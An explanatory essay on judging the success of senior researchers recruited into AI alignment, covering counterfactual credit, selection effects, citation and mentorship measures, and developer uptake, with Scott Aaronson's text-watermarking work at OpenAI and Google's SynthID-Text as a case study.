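# Judging which senior researchers recruited into AI alignment succeeded: measures, selection effects and counterfactuals

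## The question and the concepts needed to answer it

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals that their designers or users intend. The UK AI Security Institute's February 2026 announcement, *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, also includes in alignment the work of building and deploying AI that avoids harmful side effects and remains under human oversight. The field developed mostly outside universities, from the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Until quite recently most academics dismissed it as "very fringe", as David Krueger, a professor of AI at the University of Montreal, put it in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Since about 2015 funders, AI companies and individual enthusiasts have tried to change that by bringing in senior recruits. These are researchers with an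 established reputation in another field, or in another part of AI, who begin substantial work on alignment.

Suppose a funder has money to recruit three or four more senior researchers. The natural approach is to pick out the past recruits who did well and ask what they had in common. Maybe they all worked closely with someone already in the field, or maybe each of them started from a well-posed technical problem. A success factor is a feature like these, offered as the explanation of why some recruits were productive. Funders can be strongly tempted to go straight from a success factor to a plan.

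Colbourn (2023), in *Offer the world's most intelligent/capable/qualified people a ridiculous amount of money*, proposed paying Fields medallists and people of similar standing about $5 million each for a year of alignment work. He was encouraged by the case of Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist who had joined OpenAI in 2022. Colbourn wrote that, on the face of it, a serious offer was all it took, though he noted that Aaronson had known about alignment for a long time. He also quoted Yudkowsky's objection that people whose genius is easy to recognise tend to work in fields with quick feedback, that they may not do equally well without it, and that the funders could not tell their good work from their bad. Colbourn found nobody willing to run the fellowship, so the disagreement was never tested. That leaves one encouraging case, and it is hard to say what it is evidence for.

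### How senior people have come in

Aaronson came to alignment through an offer from OpenAI. In *OpenAI!* (June 2022), he recounts that readers of his blog asked what it would take to get him to work on alignment. He answered that it wasn't mostly about money, and that he would need an answerable technical question on which he had an unusual angle. Jan Leike of OpenAI saw the exchange and asked whether he was serious. After many conversations, Aaronson decided that he was and took a year's leave from the University of Texas, keeping 30 percent of his time for his quantum computing centre and his students.

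Other researchers stay at their institutions and take a grant. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are economists who study how rules and information shape behaviour. They and their colleagues hold one of the first 60 awards from the Alignment Project, a fund that the UK AI Security Institute set up with partners, and they are applying their existing tools to the control of AI systems.

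Daniel Murfet was an algebraic geometer at the University of Melbourne who had taken up singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics that uses geometry to analyse learning machines. In episode *31* of the podcast AXRP (2024), he recalled that Alexander Oldenziel approached him and asked whether the theory had any relevance to alignment. Murfet first answered no. He then read more, changed his mind, and by the middle of 2023 had sketched the ideas that grew into developmental interpretability, a research agenda that studies how structure forms inside a neural network during training. According to *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*, a profile on the site of MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, he left academia in early 2025 to direct research at Timaeus, an AI safety organisation.

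Some researchers move into alignment without being recruited. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for his part in creating deep learning, described in 2023 how ChatGPT and then GPT-4 overturned his estimate of when human-level AI would arrive. His views changed over a winter and a spring, and his account mentions no recruiter. According to LawZero's *Yoshua Bengio*, he decided that year to devote the rest of his career to reducing catastrophic risks from AI, and in 2025 he founded the non-profit LawZero for that purpose.

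The routes overlap. LawZero, Bengio's organisation, also holds one of the Alignment Project's 60 grants, but Bengio moved into alignment before the fund awarded it. It would therefore be a mistake to treat a list of the fund's recipients as a record of people it brought into alignment.

### Some vocabulary

A counterfactual is what would have happened if some event had not. For example, if Oldenziel had never found Murfet, Murfet might have spent 2023 on alignment anyway, or on singular learning theory for its own sake. Statisticians write Y(1) for the outcome with an intervention and Y(0) for the outcome without it. Here Y(1) could be the alignment work a scientist does if she is recruited, and Y(0) the alignment work she does if she isn't. The effect of recruiting her is the difference between the two. *Assumptions of IV Methods for Observational Epidemiology* (2010) puts at the centre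 of its definition the fact that nobody can observe both. Once she has taken the job, we can't observe the work she would have done without being recruited.

So people compare recruits with somebody else, which can go wrong in several ways. One is a selection effect, a difference between groups that comes from who entered them rather than from what anyone did to them. For example, Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, recommended $5,555,550 over five years for a new centre at Berkeley under the computer scientist Stuart Russell. One reason Open Philanthropy (2016) gave was that Russell already seemed more focused on the risks of advanced AI than any comparably senior mainstream academic it knew of. A comparison of his later safety research with an average Berkeley professor's would show a large gap, but much of that gap existed before the grant.

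Survivorship bias is the selection effect that arises afterwards, when someone studies only the cases that lasted or became known. For example, a funder who interviews the eminent people now working on alignment will miss a topologist who tried it for a year and left.

Predisposition means any interest, beliefs, contacts or skills that a person had before anyone tried to recruit them. Aaronson, for example, began his doctorate in AI before switching to quantum computing, and he had known of the people worried about AI risk since about 2005.

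A confounder is a third factor that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. Suppose recruits who collaborated closely with alignment researchers wrote better papers than recruits who worked alone. Recruits who had cared about alignment for years would be more likely both to seek out such collaborators and to stick with a hard problem, so the collaboration could look useful even if it had no effect.

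Predisposition is probably the most worrying confounder, because recruiters look for it, with good reason. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been vetting applicants for a new team, told Transformer that it is "just so much easier" when he already knows the applicant. But when recruiters pick people who have contacts and prior interest, it is harder to tell afterwards whether the recruiting or the prior interest led to the outcome.

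### Three uses of a success factor

Suppose the funder has found a reliable success factor, which is that the productive recruits had been reading about alignment before anyone approached them. How can she use it?

She can use it to decide whom to approach, and for that she only needs a prediction. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) compares two decisions about rain. Someone facing a drought should pay for a rain dance only if dancing causes rain. Someone who sees clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella needs only a good forecast. Drawing up a list of names is roughly like the umbrella decision. If prior reading goes together with good work later, the funder can favour people who had done the reading without knowing whether it helped them or whether the same curiosity led to both.

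She can also use it to decide how to support the people she recruits, for example by giving every newcomer a reading list and a free month. For that, she needs to know what would happen to people who read because she told them to, but the readers in her sample chose to read. *Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026) states the general rule that high predictive accuracy does not identify a causal effect. If reading was only a sign of an interest the people in her sample already had, her programme will produce well-read people who then go back to their own subjects.

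Or she can use it to work out how much credit she deserves, which is a question about the past and about particular people. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (2021) traces the contrast between predicting what an intervention will do and judging what caused something that has already happened to John Stuart Mill in 1843. Dawid (2014) argues in *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective* that one can assess the future effects of an intervention without counterfactuals, but that some form of counterfactual reasoning appears unavoidable in judging what caused an observed outcome. His examples are legal cases, where a court wants to assign blame, and assigning credit seems to be the same problem applied to good outcomes.

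The answers can be far apart, as in this invented example. The funder approaches 40 eminent scientists, 20 who had been reading about alignment and 20 who had not. Ten of the readers and two of the non-readers go on to do good alignment work, so prior reading predicts success very well (50 percent against 10 percent). Now suppose that eight of those ten readers would have done the work without her, and neither of the two non-readers would have. Then her approaches added two researchers in each group, or four in total rather than twelve. Readers were five times as likely to succeed, but approaching a non-reader was just as likely to add a researcher.

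This also complicates the umbrella comparison. A prediction is enough to decide whom to approach if the funder wants to end up surrounded by people who do good work. If she wants to increase the amount of good work in the world, she has to account for the eight who were coming anyway, so the choice of names also depends on a counterfactual. Had there been nine instead of eight, the non-readers would have been the better choice. A forecast is still the right place to start, since approaching a scientist who will do nothing useful afterward serves neither aim. But it isn't enough for a funder with the second aim, which most alignment funders would presumably say they have.

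Even an experiment would not show whether the funder's approach made the difference for a particular person. Suppose she approaches 20 readers at random, leaves 20 similar ones alone, and finds ten successes in the first group and eight in the second. Perhaps eight of the ten would have come anyway and she won over two. Or perhaps she won over all ten and put off eight others who would have come if left alone (a very large cheque might well do this to some people). The totals would be the same in both cases. She needs only the net gain of two in twenty to plan the next round, but the chance that her approach made the difference for a particular professor who succeeded could be anything from one in five to certainty.

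Open Philanthropy's write-up of the Berkeley grant contains both a forecast and a claim about what Russell would do without new funding. The forecast gave a 50 percent chance that within two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and would have a reasonably good reputation with one or more of the funder's technical advisers. If that came true, it would be evidence of the funder's good judgement about Russell, but it would not show whether the centre owed its existence to the grant. That depends on the other claim, that Russell would not plan to announce a centre of this kind without substantial new funding, and this is much harder to check than the forecast. Russell had also applied to the National Science Foundation for roughly $7 million to $10 million over ten years, so the counterfactual also depends on what he would have done with that money.

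A scientist's public statement about what would tempt him is a decent predictor that he is worth writing to. But saying that a serious offer was all it took to recruit Aaronson is a causal claim, and his own account includes several other factors. He had kept away from the subject for years because he could not see what anyone should do about it. By 2022 he thought that Paul Christiano, once his student at MIT, and others had laid the foundations of a mathematical theory, and GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E 2 had made the worry seem prudent to him. If Leike had sent the same letter ten years earlier, Aaronson might have politely declined.

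### Three things that "without the recruiter" can mean

The simplest possibility is that the person would have entered the field anyway, in which case the recruiter deserves no credit for the entry, whatever the person goes on to achieve. Bengio, for example, entered without being recruited. If a funder had made him a generous offer in February 2023, he might have accepted, and everyone involved could have sincerely believed that the offer caused his move. Money can still matter to someone who is already committed. Open Philanthropy expected the Berkeley grant to give existing researchers more time for the subject and to bring more people into the field than would otherwise have entered, so its case for the grant did not depend on converting Russell.

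Another possibility is acceleration, where the person would have come anyway and recruitment only made it happen sooner. The recruiter's contribution is then the work done in the years gained, plus whatever other people built on it in the meantime. Bengio read Russell's book on the dangers of uncontrolled AI in preprint, before it appeared in 2019. He writes that he followed the argument intellectually but carried on with his research as before. If a friend had persuaded him to switch then, about four years before he did, the friend could claim credit for those four years of alignment work but not for the rest of his career. Those years might have been worth more than four later ones, because the field had so few senior people at the time, but this is still a much smaller claim than "we recruited Bengio".

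It is also hard to learn by asking researchers how long they would have taken to move into alignment without being recruited. Bengio told Fortune (2026) that he had begun to understand catastrophic risk about three years earlier, which leaves out the 2019 preprint. The two accounts can be reconciled, since he distinguishes knowing the argument from feeling its force, but someone who had only the interview would miss evidence that he was already predisposed.

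Acceleration has probably become the more common case as the subject has become respectable. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that safety is now a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. Organisers of a 2025 programme on the mathematics of AI safety at the University of Sydney, Murfet among them, wrote that many mathematicians want to contribute but lack a clear entry point. The organisers have an incentive to believe this, and people who want to contribute may never do so. If they are right, though, many mathematicians are already waiting for a way in, and a recruiter who brings in one of those readiest to join has mostly helped that person start sooner.

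The remaining possibility is that someone else would have produced the same result. A recruiter can be wholly responsible for a scientist's move and still have changed little, if others were about to do what the scientist did. Aaronson, who was bringing complexity theory to AI safety, made roughly this point when he wrote that Christiano was largely responsible for having already brought its intuitions there. The field would therefore have had some complexity theory without Aaronson, but this doesn't make him redundant, since two people can use the same theory on different problems.

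The value of a grant also depends on what the money would otherwise have funded. The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. If Bergemann and Morris had withdrawn, their share would presumably have gone to one of the 41 shortlisted proposals that missed out. Perhaps nobody would then have written their papers, but the replacement would have written others. The value of funding the two economists is therefore the difference between what they produce and what the replacement would have produced.

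Murfet's case shows how little even a frank account can settle about what would have happened otherwise. He might have come to alignment without Oldenziel. He was already serious about deep learning, having been drawn in by AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of Go, and by an early paper on how performance improves with scale. He says that his belief in continued progress was half of what made him take alignment seriously. The other half was reading the alignment literature, which by his account he did after Oldenziel's question, and this is some evidence that the question mattered. Few others could probably have done Murfet's work, because the singular learning theory community was very small when he joined it, mostly its founder Sumio Watanabe with his students and a few collaborators in Japan. But Oldenziel had thought of the connection to alignment before Murfet believed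 in it, and Murfet says that Oldenziel, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and his own students all helped to develop the agenda. Oldenziel may have brought the field a researcher it would otherwise have lacked, brought him in a few years earlier, or started an agenda that others would have developed anyway.

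## Citations and trained students as measures of success

The alignment work Murfet went on to do is the observable part of his story, but even that is hard to measure. Funders and universities tend to fall back on counting a researcher's citations and the students they have trained.

### How citation measures work

*A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (Waltman, 2015) explains the basic measures using five papers with 14, 12, 3, 1 and 0 citations. The total is 30 and the average is 6. If ten citations make a paper highly cited, two of the five (40 percent) qualify. The h-index is the largest number h such that h of the papers have at least h citations each. Here it is 3, because three papers have at least three citations but only two have four or more.

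A researcher's total citations and h-index never fall as she publishes more, so a senior recruit keeps what she earned in her old field. A number theorist with an h-index of 60 will still have it after a year at an AI company in which she produces nothing. Counting only her alignment papers would exclude the earlier work, but there may be just three or four of them. In most fields a few papers collect most of the citations (two papers have 26 of the 30 in Waltman's example), so her average would mostly depend on whether one of her alignment papers was highly cited.

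Raw counts also mislead when we compare fields or years, because some fields cite much more than others and old papers have had longer to collect citations. Waltman and van Eck (2018), in *Field normalization of scientometric indicators*, describe the usual correction, which is to divide a paper's citations by the average for all papers from the same field and year. As an invented example, take a topologist whose 2019 paper on knots has 12 citations, when the average topology paper from that year has 4. Its normalised score is 12/4 = 3. Her 2024 alignment paper has 30 citations, but the average alignment paper from 2024 has 40, so it scores 30/40 = 0.75. On raw counts the alignment paper did two and a half times as well as the knot paper, and on normalised counts it did a quarter as well. (Some fall of this kind is common when researchers move away from their earlier work, which is called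 the pivot penalty.)

Another correction is to check whether a paper is in the top 10 percent or top 1 percent of its field and year, which stops one very highly cited paper from dominating the result. *A field- and time-normalized Bayesian approach to measuring the impact* (2024) cites a comparison in which percentile scores suffered less from field and time biases than averages did. It also describes normalising by calendar year as imprecise for recent papers. A paper from January has had eleven months longer to collect citations than one from December, and this matters much more after one year than after ten. Most senior recruits to alignment joined recently, so this imprecision affects most of their alignment papers.

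A score that compares a paper's citations with the average for its field depends on how the field is defined, and Waltman and van Eck argue that there is no objective way to choose. If the field is too broad, the score mixes different citation habits. If it is narrow enough, every paper is about average for its topic and the score is uninformative. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from ETO, a Georgetown University project that tracks research output, puts the average AI safety article at 28 citations and the average AI article at 16. A safety paper with 24 citations would score 1.5 against AI as a whole and about 0.86 against AI safety. These averages pool several years, so the scores are only rough, but a funder could honestly report the same recruit's paper as well above average or somewhat below it.

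Citation measures also depend on how credit is assigned to co-authors. Full counting gives every author credit for the whole paper, and fractional counting gives each of n authors 1/n of it. The first International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chaired, was published in January 2025 with 96 listed authors, including Stuart Russell and the economist Daron Acemoglu. Full counting credits Bengio and Acemoglu each with the whole report, and fractional counting credits each with about one percent, which is surely unfair to Bengio. The contributor pages of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) are more informative because they group people by role, listing Acemoglu as a senior adviser. Citation databases generally don't record such roles.

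Nearly all of these measures leave out cost. Waltman and van Eck describe an exception, which Giovanni Abramo and Ciriaco Andrea D'Angelo developed for Italian researchers. It divides the sum of a researcher's normalised citation scores by their salary. To match a researcher paid $200,000 on this indicator, someone on one of Colbourn's proposed $5 million fellowships would need 25 times the normalised citations.

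### What counts of alignment papers miss

Citation counts can miss a lot of alignment work because it appears in places that databases cover badly. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish, which he considers far too slow for work on the newest models. Many researchers instead post preprints, or write on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two discussion sites where much of the field's debate takes place. The large databases Web of Science and Scopus concentrate on journals, conference proceedings and books. Google Scholar also includes preprints and technical reports, but Waltman's review describes many inaccuracies in it and some scope for manipulating the counts.

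Some work is never published, so it earns no citations. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewed papers before release, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. If a recruit at such a company does useful work that the company keeps private, outsiders can't distinguish her from a recruit who did nothing.

Recent attempts to count the field's papers have the same gaps. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to classify, by title and abstract, all 55,794 papers that three leading machine learning conferences accepted from 2019 to mid-2026. It found 2,328 safety papers. The yearly number rose from 9 in 2019 (0.3 percent of accepted papers) to 999 in 2026 (8.3 percent), not counting the last of the 2026 conferences. The paper leaves out preprints, reports and blog posts, which it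 calls "a large part of safety work". It also doesn't analyze citations, so it can show that a recruit published but not whether anyone used the result.

Coverage is also uneven across topics. The same count includes 657 papers on interpretability, 27 on agent foundations (the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems) and only 9 on control (keeping AI systems safe even if they are trying to cause harm). Someone like Murfet, who works on interpretability, has a reasonable chance of being counted. Bergemann and Morris, the economists applying their tools to control, would probably publish in economics journals and not be counted.

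In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They filtered these by keyword and then with a language model, which left 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics by 20,690 authors. Their analysis of who works with whom includes only the 4,564 authors with two or more of these papers. That cutoff is reasonable for studying a network, but it excludes both the senior recruit who wrote one important paper and the one who wrote one poor paper and left.

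Roytburg and Miller study co-authorship rather than citation, because they think writing a paper together shows fuller engagement with someone's research than citing it does. Their approach suggests that a recruit could also be valuable as a link between alignment and a different community. They find that the best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58 percent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, but the figure was still 52.9 percent when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random. Most of the concentration therefore comes from the shape of the network, in which a few people have a great many co-authors, rather than from anything special about the people who bridge the two fields.

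The field's growth also makes it hard to compare citation counts for papers from different years. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) finds that publications have increased since 2016, and the conference count has more than twenty times as many safety papers in 2026 as in 2022. A decent paper from 2022 has therefore had a rapidly growing number of later authors who could cite it. Comparing papers from the same year partly corrects for this, provided that the comparison is with alignment papers. ETO's figures don't quite allow that, because its deliberately very broad definition of AI safety includes about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023, while the three-conference count has 215 for 2019 to 2023. The two counts also cover different venues, but clearly most of the articles ETO averages over are not alignment research in the sense that a funder of senior recruits has in mind.

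### How much fame adds

In 1968, Robert Merton, a sociologist of science, described the Matthew effect, in which eminent scientists get more recognition than unknown ones for work of the same quality. If the effect is large, citations are a bad way to judge people whom funders recruited for their eminence. The effect is hard to measure, though, because eminent scientists may also write better papers.

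Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012), in *Matthew*, got around this by tracking citations to scientists' old papers after the scientists won a major honour, appointment as an investigator of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American funder of biomedical research. An appointment in 1995 can't improve a paper from 1994, so if the paper then gets more citations than it otherwise would have, the change must come from how other people see it.

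The study followed 424 scientists who became HHMI investigators between 1984 and 2003. To estimate what would have happened without the appointments, it looked for a match for each of their earlier papers in the work of 2,375 scientists who had won early-career prizes in the same fields. A match had to come from the same journal and year, have about the same number of authors with the scientist in the same position on the list, and have a nearly identical citation record up to the year before the appointment. The study found matches for 3,636 of the investigators' 7,469 earlier papers.

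Across all the pairs, citations to the winners' papers rose slightly in the first year, and the gain then faded. Almost all of it came from papers published in the year just before the appointment. Those papers gained 24 citations over the following ten years, taking them from 68 to 92, or from the 72nd to the 81st percentile.

Azoulay and colleagues also ran a more conventional comparison, matching similar scientists and looking at papers they wrote after the appointment. The winners had a lasting advantage of about 12 percent. More than a third of that advantage disappeared when the papers also had to come from the same journal, which suggests that the winners were partly writing better papers. HHMI investigators get large budgets, which presumably helps. MIT News' *How the Matthew Effect helps some scientific papers gain popularity*, reporting on the later journal version, gives 12 percent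 as the overall gain for papers that predate the appointment. The working paper instead gives that figure for the conventional comparison, but both versions describe a modest effect.

It isn't obvious how this carries over to alignment. The gain was larger for papers that were on novel topics, drew on distant fields or appeared in less prestigious journals, where it was about twice as large. Readers seem to rely on the author's name when they have trouble judging the work, and a preprint in which a famous complexity theorist applies his tools to AI safety is hard to judge. But the gain was smaller for scientists who were already eminent, and senior recruits are eminent almost by definition.

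Some evidence from unreviewed work suggests the effect is real. Azoulay and colleagues describe a study by Timothy Simcoe and David Waguespack of proposals for internet standards. Anyone can submit or read these proposals, much like preprints. Announcements of proposals sometimes shortened the author list to "et al.", more or less at random. When this hid a high-status name, people were less likely to download the proposal than when it hid a low-status one.

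Fame probably increases a senior recruit's citations, perhaps by around a third for a recent paper if the largest HHMI result is a guide. That could easily reverse the order of two recruits with similar records, but it couldn't explain why one recruit has ten times the citations of another who is equally eminent. Comparisons between a famous recruit and an unknown young researcher are less reliable, because both groups in the HHMI study were already distinguished, and Azoulay and colleagues think the effect may be much larger for people who start with less status.

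A researcher's employer may also affect her citation count. In ETO's *AI safety* tables for 2019 to 2024, articles with at least one Microsoft author average 99.7 citations, against 48.1 for all articles with an American author. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports a similar advantage for papers funded by large technology companies. These companies also have more computing power and choose whom to hire and fund, so the advantage is at least partly a selection effect. Still, a recruit who moves from a university to a company could well be cited more for reasons that have little to do with her ideas.

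### Counting trained students

Students matter more for senior recruits than for most people who enter alignment, because a professor can train others for decades. A funder could count a recruit's graduates, count only those still in alignment some years later, or try to assess what those people went on to do. The last measure is closest to what the funder wants to know, and it takes the longest. If a professor took on his first alignment student in 2022, the student might finish in 2027. Nobody could tell whether she had stayed in the field until around 2030, after the funder had made several more rounds of decisions.

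Deciding which students to count is difficult. Aaronson taught Paul Christiano, who is among the most influential people in alignment, years before doing any alignment work himself, and Christiano influenced Aaronson on this subject more than the reverse. A simple count would still list Christiano as Aaronson's greatest success. The students in the alignment group Aaronson has since set up at Texas would be a fairer test.

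Students can also draw professors into the field. Transformer quotes a 2024 paper by Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe on how demand for advisors pushed some academics in language processing towards mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what computations a neural network performs. If a professor moved into alignment because her students wanted to work on it, it would be odd to count those students as a result of recruiting her.

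Good students choose famous supervisors. Merton counted outstanding graduate students among the resources that flow to scientists of high status. If every one of a Turing Award winner's students does excellent work, he may be a wonderful teacher, or he may have chosen them from 500 applicants who would have done excellent work with anybody.

Two large studies of mentorship try to separate these explanations. Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral (2010), in *The role of mentorship in protégé performance*, used the Mathematics Genealogy Project, a database of who supervised whose doctorate. They measured success by how many students each mathematician's students went on to train, and compared this with the number expected if the genealogy were rewired at random. When a supervisor trained many students over a career, those from the first third of that career went on to train 29 percent more students than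 expected, while those from the last third trained 31 percent fewer.

Prolific supervisors' late students did worst, which counts against the view that supervisors only select. These supervisors are usually better known at 60 than at 35, so if fame brought better students and nothing else mattered, the late students should have done best. The cause could be that older supervisors have less time for each student, or that ambitious students avoid crowded groups, so the result doesn't prove that teaching made the difference. The study also measures how many students people train, not how good their mathematics is. Still, it should worry a funder who is recruiting people late in their careers partly for the students they will train.

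Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, studied nearly 40,000 scientists in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics. Like Azoulay and colleagues, they used the timing of prizes. They grouped mentors with similar records and reputations, one of whom would later win a prize, and looked at the students the future winner had trained before winning. Those students could not have chosen their mentor because of the prize. They were two to four times as likely as the matched students of the other mentors to win prizes themselves, enter the National Academy of Sciences or become stars in their fields.

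That is a big difference, and the matching removes the most obvious kind of selection, but not all of it. An able student may notice that one of two supervisors with similar publication lists is a much better scientist, years before a prize committee does. The mentor's prize could also help the students through better recommendations and nominations. I would therefore read the two-to-four-fold figure as an upper limit on the effect of mentoring.

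Demand for alignment training affects what a supervisor's students would have done without her. Applications to the MATS training programme have risen roughly twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer, and its admission rate is nearly as low as Harvard's. With that many applicants, a new supervisor probably adds a trained researcher to the field, because she creates one more place. But the researcher she adds is the applicant who would otherwise have just missed out, since her best student would most likely have found a place with someone else.

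### When the two measures disagree

Suppose that two recruits enter alignment in the same year. One joins an AI company and in eight years co-authors ten papers, each with 20 authors and a normalised score of 4. The other stays at his university and writes five papers, each with one co-author and a score of 1. He also supervises four doctoral students, three of whom stay in alignment.

| Measure after eight years | Company recruit | University recruit |
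|---|---|---|
| Normalised citations, full counting | 40 | 5 |
| Normalised citations, fractional counting | 2 | 2.5 |
| Doctoral graduates | 0 | 4 |
| Graduates still in alignment | 0 | 3 |

The company recruit has eight times as many citations as the other recruit under full counting but slightly fewer under fractional counting, and she has trained no students. If the funder had reviewed them after three years, neither recruit would have had any graduates, so citations would have been the only measure available. Early reviews will therefore tend to favour recruits who go to companies and join large teams, whatever the long-run result.

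The company recruit may have done a good deal of mentoring outside doctoral supervision. In the three-conference count, Google DeepMind led 42 safety papers but had at least one author on 107. The explanation given there is that company researchers often co-author and mentor work that others lead. MATS led the most papers, 48, but a paper is credited to a training programme even when the programme appears only in the acknowledgements. Someone who mentored for MATS every summer could have very little of that work recorded under her own name.

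The two measures are also not independent, because a supervisor collects citations for his students' papers only if he is a co-author. Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi found that the most successful students worked on original topics and wrote only a small fraction of their papers with their mentors. If that also holds in alignment, the university recruit's citations will leave out most of his best students' work, and a funder who counts only the students who continued his research agenda will miss it too.

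## Uptake by developers and influence on research agendas as measures of success

Uptake means that an AI developer uses a research result in training, testing or deploying a system. A recruit could collect thousands of citations and train a dozen students without any AI company changing what it does. For many funders, changing what these companies do is the main aim, because the companies build the systems that alignment researchers want to make safe.

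The best evidence of uptake is code running in a product. A system card, the document a developer publishes with a new model to describe its tests and safeguards, is also good evidence if it names the method. A public statement by someone at the company that a result shaped a design choice is useful but harder to check. A citation in a technical report is weak evidence, since it shows only that someone who wrote the report had heard of the work.

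These measures depend on what companies disclose. In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* (2022), Aaronson said that OpenAI was happy for him to talk about AI safety, but not about the capabilities of its newest systems. Outsiders know about his main project there, a watermark for text, largely because of that permission. The project is a good test of uptake as a measure because one company built a prototype and dropped it, while another put something very similar into its product.

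### How the watermark works

Aaronson wanted projects that OpenAI could deploy in its current systems, that addressed a real safety worry, and to which theoretical computer science could contribute. He had feared that nothing would meet all three conditions, but a watermark seemed to. It is a hidden statistical signal in a model's choice of words, which someone with a secret key can use to show that the model wrote the text. Aaronson was thinking of misuses such as plagiarism, mass-produced propaganda, and imitating someone's style to incriminate them. Most of the misuses he could think of required hiding the model's involvement, so a watermark would make nearly all of them harder.

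A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the company's server picks one at random according to those probabilities. Aaronson's scheme changes only how the server picks. It uses a pseudorandom function, a calculation whose results look random to anyone without the key. For each candidate token, the server gives the function the last few tokens plus the candidate, and gets back a number r between 0 and 1.

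If the candidates are all equally likely, the server picks the one with the highest r. If they have different probabilities p, it picks the one with the highest r^(1/p). This rule picks each token with probability exactly p. The highest r^(1/p) belongs to the token with the lowest −ln(r)/p, which behaves like the waiting time for a bus that arrives at random at an average rate of p per minute. If three bus lines run at rates of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the first bus to arrive will be from the first line 60 percent of the time, just as a token with probability 0.6 wins 60 percent of the time. The quality of the text therefore doesn't suffer, which Aaronson says in *Theory and AI Alignment* was the part people found counterintuitive.

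To check a document, someone with the key recalculates r for each token. A human writer doesn't know the key, so the values in human text are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while those in watermarked text tend to be higher. The detector can add up −ln(1−r) over the whole text. This averages 1 per token for human text, and 1.5 for watermarked text if the model was choosing between two equally likely tokens at every step. After 300 tokens, the expected totals are 300 and 450. The human total has a standard deviation of about 17, so it would almost never reach 450 by chance.

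But if the model is certain of every token, the watermarked text also averages 1 and there is nothing to detect. Aaronson's example is a list of the first hundred prime numbers. He proved an upper bound on how many tokens the detector needs, and this bound depends on how uncertain the model is on average. Hendrik Kirchner, an engineer at OpenAI, built a working prototype, and a few hundred tokens seemed to be enough in practice.

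The signal remains if someone changes a few words or reorders some sentences, but paraphrasing the text with another AI system removes it. A student can also remove it by asking for the essay in French and putting it through a translation program.

### What the companies did with it

OpenAI never deployed the watermark. In 2022 Aaronson hoped it would come out with future GPT models. In May 2024 he wrote in *Openness on OpenAI* that he still planned to spend his last months at the company "shepherding watermarking toward deployment", and he was pleased that interest had risen at OpenAI, at other companies and among legislators in the United States and Europe. By late 2025 he was saying that OpenAI had decided against the project. In the spring of 2024, someone reviewing his appointment could reasonably have recorded uptake as likely.

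Aaronson says one of OpenAI's worries was that customers would hate watermarking and leave for a competitor. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024 that nearly 30 percent of ChatGPT users surveyed by OpenAI said they would use it less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't. Even a watermark that doesn't make the writing worse can drive away people who don't want anyone to know they used ChatGPT.

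Google DeepMind deployed a text watermark, SynthID-Text, in its Gemini models. Aaronson calls it "extremely similar" to his proposal. Sumanth Dathathri and colleagues described it in Nature in October 2024. The server draws several candidate tokens from the model's probabilities and enters them in a knockout tournament, in which keyed pseudorandom functions decide each match. The winner goes into the text. One version leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, as Aaronson's scheme does. Dathathri and colleagues compared their method with his, which they call Gumbel sampling. They also ran a live test on nearly 20 million Gemini responses and found no significant difference in how users rated watermarked and unwatermarked responses.

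The watermarking idea is in a major product, but Aaronson says that people must apply to use the detector and that Google has been "stingy" about granting access. His colleagues at other universities keep asking him for a way to tell whether students used AI, but SynthID-Text is of limited use to them. Code in a product is the best evidence of uptake, but here most of the people it could help can't yet benefit from it.

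### How much credit is left for Aaronson

OpenAI recruited Aaronson but did not add his kind of watermark to ChatGPT. ChatGPT would also have lacked one if he had declined, so recruiting him made no difference to watermarking in OpenAI's own products.

Text watermarking would probably have been developed without Aaronson. In January 2023, about two months after his lecture, John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland published *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. At each step, their method uses the preceding text to sort the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list, and makes the green tokens more likely. With lists of equal size, a human will use green tokens about half the time, so a text with far more of them probably came from the model. The paper mentions Aaronson's project but says its details were not yet available. If the Maryland group would have published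 anyway, Aaronson brought the general idea forward by a few months at most.

Aaronson has a better claim to the more specific idea of a watermark that leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, because the Maryland method changes them. But Google DeepMind had released a watermark for images in 2023 and had its own reasons to want one for text. The comparison in the Nature paper shows that the DeepMind team knew of Aaronson's scheme by the time they published, but not whether they started from his idea or learned of it after designing their own. To find out, someone would have to ask the engineers when they first heard of his scheme and what they were planning before then.

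Aaronson credits the theorists Sam Gunn (once his undergraduate student), Miranda Christ, Or Zamir and Boaz Barak with insights about watermarking well beyond his own. Some of them might not have taken up the problem without him, and his influence on them may turn out to be a larger contribution than anything in Gemini.

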